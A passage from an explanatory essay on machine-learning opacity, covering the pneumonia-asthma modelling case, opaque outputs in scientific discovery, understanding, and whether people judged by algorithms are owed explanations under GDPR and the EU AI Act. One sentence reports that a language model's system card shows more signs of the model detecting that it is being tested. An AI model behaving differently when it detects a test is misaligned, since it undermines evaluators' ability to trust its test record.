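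The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

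The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct this error, such as removing asthma from the data, but worried about similar errors they had not noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care. They chose logistic regression for the planned trial, although it was less accurate.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a model that people can read. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died, and recorded 46 features of each, such as age, heart rate and test results. The model has the form

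risk score = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fⱼ* is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a chart for a pair of features. After training on 9,847 patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857 on the other 4,352, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks had earlier beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so this model achieved most of that gain without being opaque. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but a doctor could delete or redraw that effect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

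A reliabilist can reply that the networks were reliable at predicting who would die under the usual care, whereas the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. Durán similarly argues that the predictions are statistically accurate but doctors read them as if all patients received the same care. This is correct, but the networks' test scores could not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same special treatment as those in the training data, so the error raised the score. Researchers found the error using a second model, not by looking inside a neural network, and someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma might have predicted it from how the data were produced. The case supports independent checks at least as much as it supports transparency, although a check on asthma could not rule out an unknown error about something else.

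Test records are even less informative when a model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for its language model GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs of such detection.

### Discovery and proof

Scientists can sometimes use an opaque system's output without having to trust it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, as long as an experiment then confirms it. Duede argues that opacity matters chiefly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, and that it does no harm when the output only suggests what to investigate.

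His main example is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between two kinds of quantity that describe a knot, one geometric and one algebraic. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature, σ, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, where chance would have given 25, so a connection probably existed. They then measured which inputs affected the network's error most, and found that three mattered far more than the rest. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. The first guess failed on some specially constructed knots. The revised version, for a knot *K* in the class they studied, was

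|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

where vol and inj are two further geometric quantities and *c* is a constant. The mathematicians proved it, and the proof never mentions the network.

Duede is less optimistic about outputs that have to stand on their own. He thinks a good test record typically falls short of what most disciplines demand, and that nobody has yet established another way to justify opaque outputs. Hurricane forecasting is a counterexample to the first claim, because a good record is what that discipline demands. A forecast is also a finding that has to stand on its own, since people must act on it before they can check it against the storm.

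The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture provides a contrasting case for testing the distinction. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. In November 2026, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The network in the knot case supplied a hint for a proof that people wrote, but this system produced the proof itself, so by Duede's test the proof's opaque origin ought to matter.

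It doesn't, because a proof can be checked by someone who knows nothing about where it came from. Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows by fixed rules, accepted this one. Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had also gone through it and understood it. The theorem would be just as secure if the model that found the proof turned out to make many errors. Duede's distinction therefore needs a small amendment, because an output that people can check separately can be a finding in its own right without its justification depending on the system that produced it.

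Someone who accepts the theorem only because Lean verified it is still relying on a computation they have not followed. But Lean's core is a fairly small program that people wrote and can inspect, so it is a much better place to end the chain of reasons that troubled Durán and Formanek. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which Lean cannot do.

### Belief and understanding

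Scientists usually want to understand a phenomenon as well as have true beliefs about it. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it represents.

Sullivan begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a board and two kinds of coin. Each coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow the model completely, but it showed only how mild preferences *could* divide a city. Studying the model more closely would not have shown whether such preferences influence where people actually live. Some evidence that they do came years later, from surveys.

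Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified which was gay 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, but the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for such pictures. Sullivan concludes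 that it does not help us understand where sexual orientation comes from.

Critics object that this works only for a weak sense of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a model requires knowing what the model has learned. They have a point, because researchers cannot look for evidence about a pattern until they know which pattern the network uses. Sullivan relies on heatmaps to rule out networks that respond to something irrelevant, and denies only that people need the finer details. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she also argues that a greater risk of harmful error calls for more outside evidence and more transparency.

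The same system can do well by the standard of reliabilism and badly by that of link uncertainty, or the reverse. The hurricane model's record justifies believing its track forecasts but does not explain why a storm turned north. To explain that, researchers would need evidence that the patterns in the network correspond to causes in the atmosphere. Schelling's model helps people understand segregation but cannot reliably predict which streets will divide. The two standards are closer in Durán's version of reliabilism, which counts a connection with established science as evidence of reliability.

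The two views agree about the pneumonia networks. The hospital wanted to know how dangerous it would be to send a patient home, but the networks had learned from patients whose treatment depended on how much danger doctors thought they were in. For asthmatics, the prediction contradicted what doctors knew about the disease.

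## Whether people judged by an opaque system are owed an explanation

People judged by an opaque system can seldom opt out of it, whereas a hospital that distrusts one can decline to use it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment specialist, had rated the customer's credit as too poor. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least adequate reasons why it could not.

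The customer was a decision-subject, meaning a person about whom a decision is made with the help of a system's output. EU law gave the customer a claim to information. Philosophers disagree about whether decision-subjects also have a moral claim to an explanation.

### Acting for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people judged by an opaque system are owed an explanation. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, the limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

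The interest at stake is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after one's own interests within an institution. People need to be able to influence its rules, plan their behaviour around them, and contest mistakes. A phone customer who doesn't know why they were refused can't tell whether to pay off a debt, correct an error in the record, or complain that the rule is unfair.

Vredenburgh applies the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private companies that control important goods. A €10 phone contract is a borderline case, since the right does not hold when little is at stake. The credit score behind the refusal matters more, because a landlord or mortgage lender could also turn the customer down over a similar score.

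The claim that people need explanations, and not just evidence of unfairness, is harder to establish. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in the United States for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on the score, without any explanation from the employers. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have recognized the score as grounds for a complaint without knowing the rule and the reasons for it. This supports free legal help at least as much as explanation, and Vredenburgh's proposal includes both. People judged by the system would have access to experts who interpret the rules for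 them, as caseworkers do for people on welfare.

To keep the burden on institutions tolerable, Vredenburgh asks them only for a high-level description of their rules, the reasons for them, and general information about what leads to good outcomes, such as what helps borrowers repay. A general description proved useful in Australia, where a program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could challenge mistaken debt notices without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

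But that program followed a rule that could be stated in one sentence. A learned system may follow no such rule, and a simplified account of it could mislead the people who rely on it. Vredenburgh accepts that this sometimes rules out opaque systems. If a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or concerns something people are entitled to, an institution should not use a system whose requirements they have no chance to understand. Vredenburgh allows rougher explanations for decisions that distribute benefits.

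Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation, even when an opaque algorithm helped make the decision.

### Human decisions are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan, but these do not reveal the hunches and brain processes behind the refusal, and nobody expects the officer to disclose those. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should have to explain its decisions only as people explain theirs to one another, in terms of beliefs and goals, and not by giving an account of its inner workings.

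Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for a double standard of transparency for algorithms and humans. One starts from the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. Saying only that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would leave out that engineers had let it depend heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people bear more responsibility for how programs decide, and should by default demand more transparency from them.

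Their other argument concerns networks whose internal features match no human concept. A network that recognizes dogs might rely on a quantity such as

*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

where each *x* is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody knows what belief this would correspond to, so the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues ask for is unavailable. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that an account of the design is then the only option.

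Both arguments show more clearly what engineers and investigators need than what the person being judged needs. Accident investigators have to know about the sensor, but a phone customer would learn nothing useful from a formula like the one above. Zednik similarly argues that Zerilli and colleagues overlook how many different people need to understand a system and how their reasons vary.

The double-standard objection also does little to weaken Vredenburgh's argument, which applies to any opaque institution. Its opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom human officials arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Vredenburgh would also object to a loan officer who refused an applicant without giving a reason. Zerilli and colleagues are right that the reasons an officer gives may not be the real ones, but they at least give the applicant something to dispute, which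 a bare score does not.

### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that some decisions require an explanation, but thinks this depends on the decision and not on who or what makes it. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but not when she starts to dance. Similarly, a program that flags suspicious card payments need not explain itself, since the cardholder can simply confirm the payment. Refusing a loan does call for an explanation, and here Robbins sees a dilemma:

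1. An explanation is useful only if somebody can check whether the considerations behind the decision were acceptable.
2. To check this, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows that can write them into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning.

If this is right, machine learning is either unsuitable for such decisions or unnecessary.

The first premise is too narrow. Suppose the phone customer is told that an unpaid bill lowered the score, but the customer had paid it. The explanation is useful whether or not unpaid bills are an acceptable consideration. Robbins is thinking of the person who uses the system and must be able to overrule it. He doubts that an applicant could judge whether, say, a particular ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. This doubt is a reason to give applicants expert help, as Vredenburgh proposes.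 Robbins also grants in a footnote that explanations can help people contest errors or find out what to change.

The second premise is true only in a weak sense. Robbins imagines a system that rejects a loan applicant for being short and living in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. Anyone can see these are bad reasons without a complete list of good ones. The third premise requires the complete list, because a programmer can't build a lending system from prohibitions alone.

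Even a complete list of acceptable factors would not be enough. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that one can know which factors are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and admission test scores, but still use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

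Robbins could answer that if there are only two approved factors, the school can fit a formula that anybody can read. This would still be machine learning but would not be opaque, so the dilemma is a stronger objection to opaque systems than to machine learning in general. A readable model may do about as well as an opaque one when the list of approved factors is short, as Caruana's model did for pneumonia, but the advantage of an opaque system may be larger when there are hundreds of factors that affect one another.

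### Explaining and justifying

Babic, one of the critics who called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold", now argues together with Cohen and Savulescu that people subject to a decision need a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one example, a man who suspects that he has an infectious disease gives blood because the blood service will test it and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without endangering anyone.

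A fully transparent decision can also be unjustified. Babic and colleagues imagine a program for allocating donor organs that is simple and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Knowing how the program worked would rightly reduce people's trust in it. A patient who asks why he is low on the waiting list should hear about medical need, the likely success of a transplant and the fairness of the overall allocation, rather than how the program works. People have to give these reasons, because an automatic method that approximates the model does not take moral considerations into account.

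Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what really moved the judge. But a trial judge writes an opinion, whereas someone has to supply the reasons for a credit score afterwards. People can often find a good reason for a decision that was made for a bad one. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that labels a criminal as dangerous because of race. The label may be correct, and other evidence might justify it, but the algorithm still reached it in an unacceptable way. Similarly, a phone customer who was refused because a foreign surname lowered their score would have a legitimate complaint, even if a low income could have justified the refusal.

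A justification of the general policy would also not reveal mistakes about one person. Dun & Bradstreet might show that people with unpaid bills often default, and that a phone company may fairly refuse them. But the customer would still need to know that the record contained an unpaid bill to show that it was someone else's. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue in *All you need is…. justification* (2026) that understanding why a decision is *correct* makes it easier to contest than transparency does. This is plausible for a complaint about the policy, but less so for a complaint about the data.

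### Who has to answer

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that the makers of an opaque system can't excuse themselves by saying that they cannot explain it either. People chose the system's purpose, selected the data, decided how to measure success and judged the result good enough to use. They can explain what they did and why, even if they can't trace how the system produced a particular output. Kroll calls it malpractice to deploy a system without finding out whether it is fit for its purpose. Suppose a lending model learned that well-dressed applicants tend to repay. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a proper review before deployment should catch the problem.

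Outsiders can also learn a good deal about a system by comparing its inputs with its outputs. The news organization ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that rates how likely people are to be arrested again, and found that the program wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. An explanation given to one arrestee would not have revealed this pattern, which is partly why Kroll thinks an individual right to explanation does not remedy opacity.

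Kroll is right that opacity does not excuse the people who deploy a system. But he also attributes inscrutability to the power of those who control systems, and treats even complexity as a choice. This explanation fits what Burrell calls secrecy better than the mismatch between machine computation and human reasoning. A company can choose not to use a large network, but once it uses one, it cannot make the network easy to understand by being open about it. The phone customer also cannot learn from records of the design process which entry in the file led to the refusal. An audit and an individual explanation uncover different faults, so the value of one is not a reason to reject the other.

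### What EU law requires

The phone customer's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Scholars disagreed about whether it contains a right to explanation. As Zednik recounts, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) based such a right on the GDPR's provision for "meaningful information about the logic involved", while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disputed it. The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Wachter and colleagues read the binding articles as requiring only general information about how a system works.

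On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision had been made. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it could help to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

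A firm that considers some of this information a trade secret must submit it to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

This procedure deals with secrecy, but it can't make a complicated system understandable. The words "actually applied" also create a problem for post-hoc explanations, because a simple model that LIME fits around one decision is not the procedure the firm applied, even when it identifies the factors that mattered. The Court's suggestion about different data avoids this problem, since the firm can rerun the real system with that data and see whether the result changes.

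### What would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ in a person's data for the decision to be different. If *x* is the person's data and *f* the system, the aim is to find the altered data *x*′ closest to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) gives the desired result.

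Suppose, with entirely invented numbers, that the phone company requires a score of at least 60 and that the scoring system computes

score = 40 + 2 × (years at current address) + 10 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) − 8 × (unpaid bills on record)

The customer has lived at the same address for one year, earns €1,800 a month and has one unpaid bill on record. The score is 40 + 2 + 18 − 8 = 52, so the company refuses the contract. Changing the data gives these results:

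| Invented change | New score | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| No unpaid bill | 60 | Accepted |
| Income of €2,600 | 60 | Accepted |
| Five years at the same address | 60 | Accepted |
| Income of €2,600, but in a job that requires moving house | 58 | Refused |

The formula makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but the firm could get the same results from an opaque system by testing altered data, which is the method's great advantage. Each line in the table describes the system itself, not a simplified model of it.

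But the firm has to choose which lines to report. Any of the first three changes would be enough, and which is "closest" to the customer's real data depends on how the firm compares €800 a month with four years at an address. If the firm mentions only income, the customer may never discover that the unpaid bill is somebody else's. As the last line shows, a customer who follows the advice about income by taking a better job in another town will lose the two points for the current address, and the firm will refuse the contract again. With hundreds of factors, there would be far too many possible changes to show in a short list.

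None of the lines explains why the number of years at an address should count. The factor might help to predict who repays, or it might mainly penalize young people and recent immigrants. Vredenburgh's proposal would require an explanation of the rule, the reasons for it and the real-world causes of repayment, whereas a counterfactual describes only the connection between the system's inputs and its output.

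### The AI Act

The EU has since added an explicit right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

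The duty falls on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, so a customer could ask that organization to explain the decision. Article 86 also covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include decisions where an employee has the final say. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in a case like the phone customer's, it may add little to the GDPR as the Court now interprets it.

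Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act to defer the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Article 86 gives a right to the person subject to a decision and doesn't regulate how systems are built, but it applies only if the system is high-risk, so anyone who invokes it before 2 December 2027 could face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

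In the meantime, the GDPR offers a surer basis for a claim. The July regulation amends three other regulations but not the GDPR. The amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR unaffected except for two articles unrelated to explanations. Any delay to Article 86 would hurt people more if their cases fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, for instance because an employee made a real decision after seeing the score.
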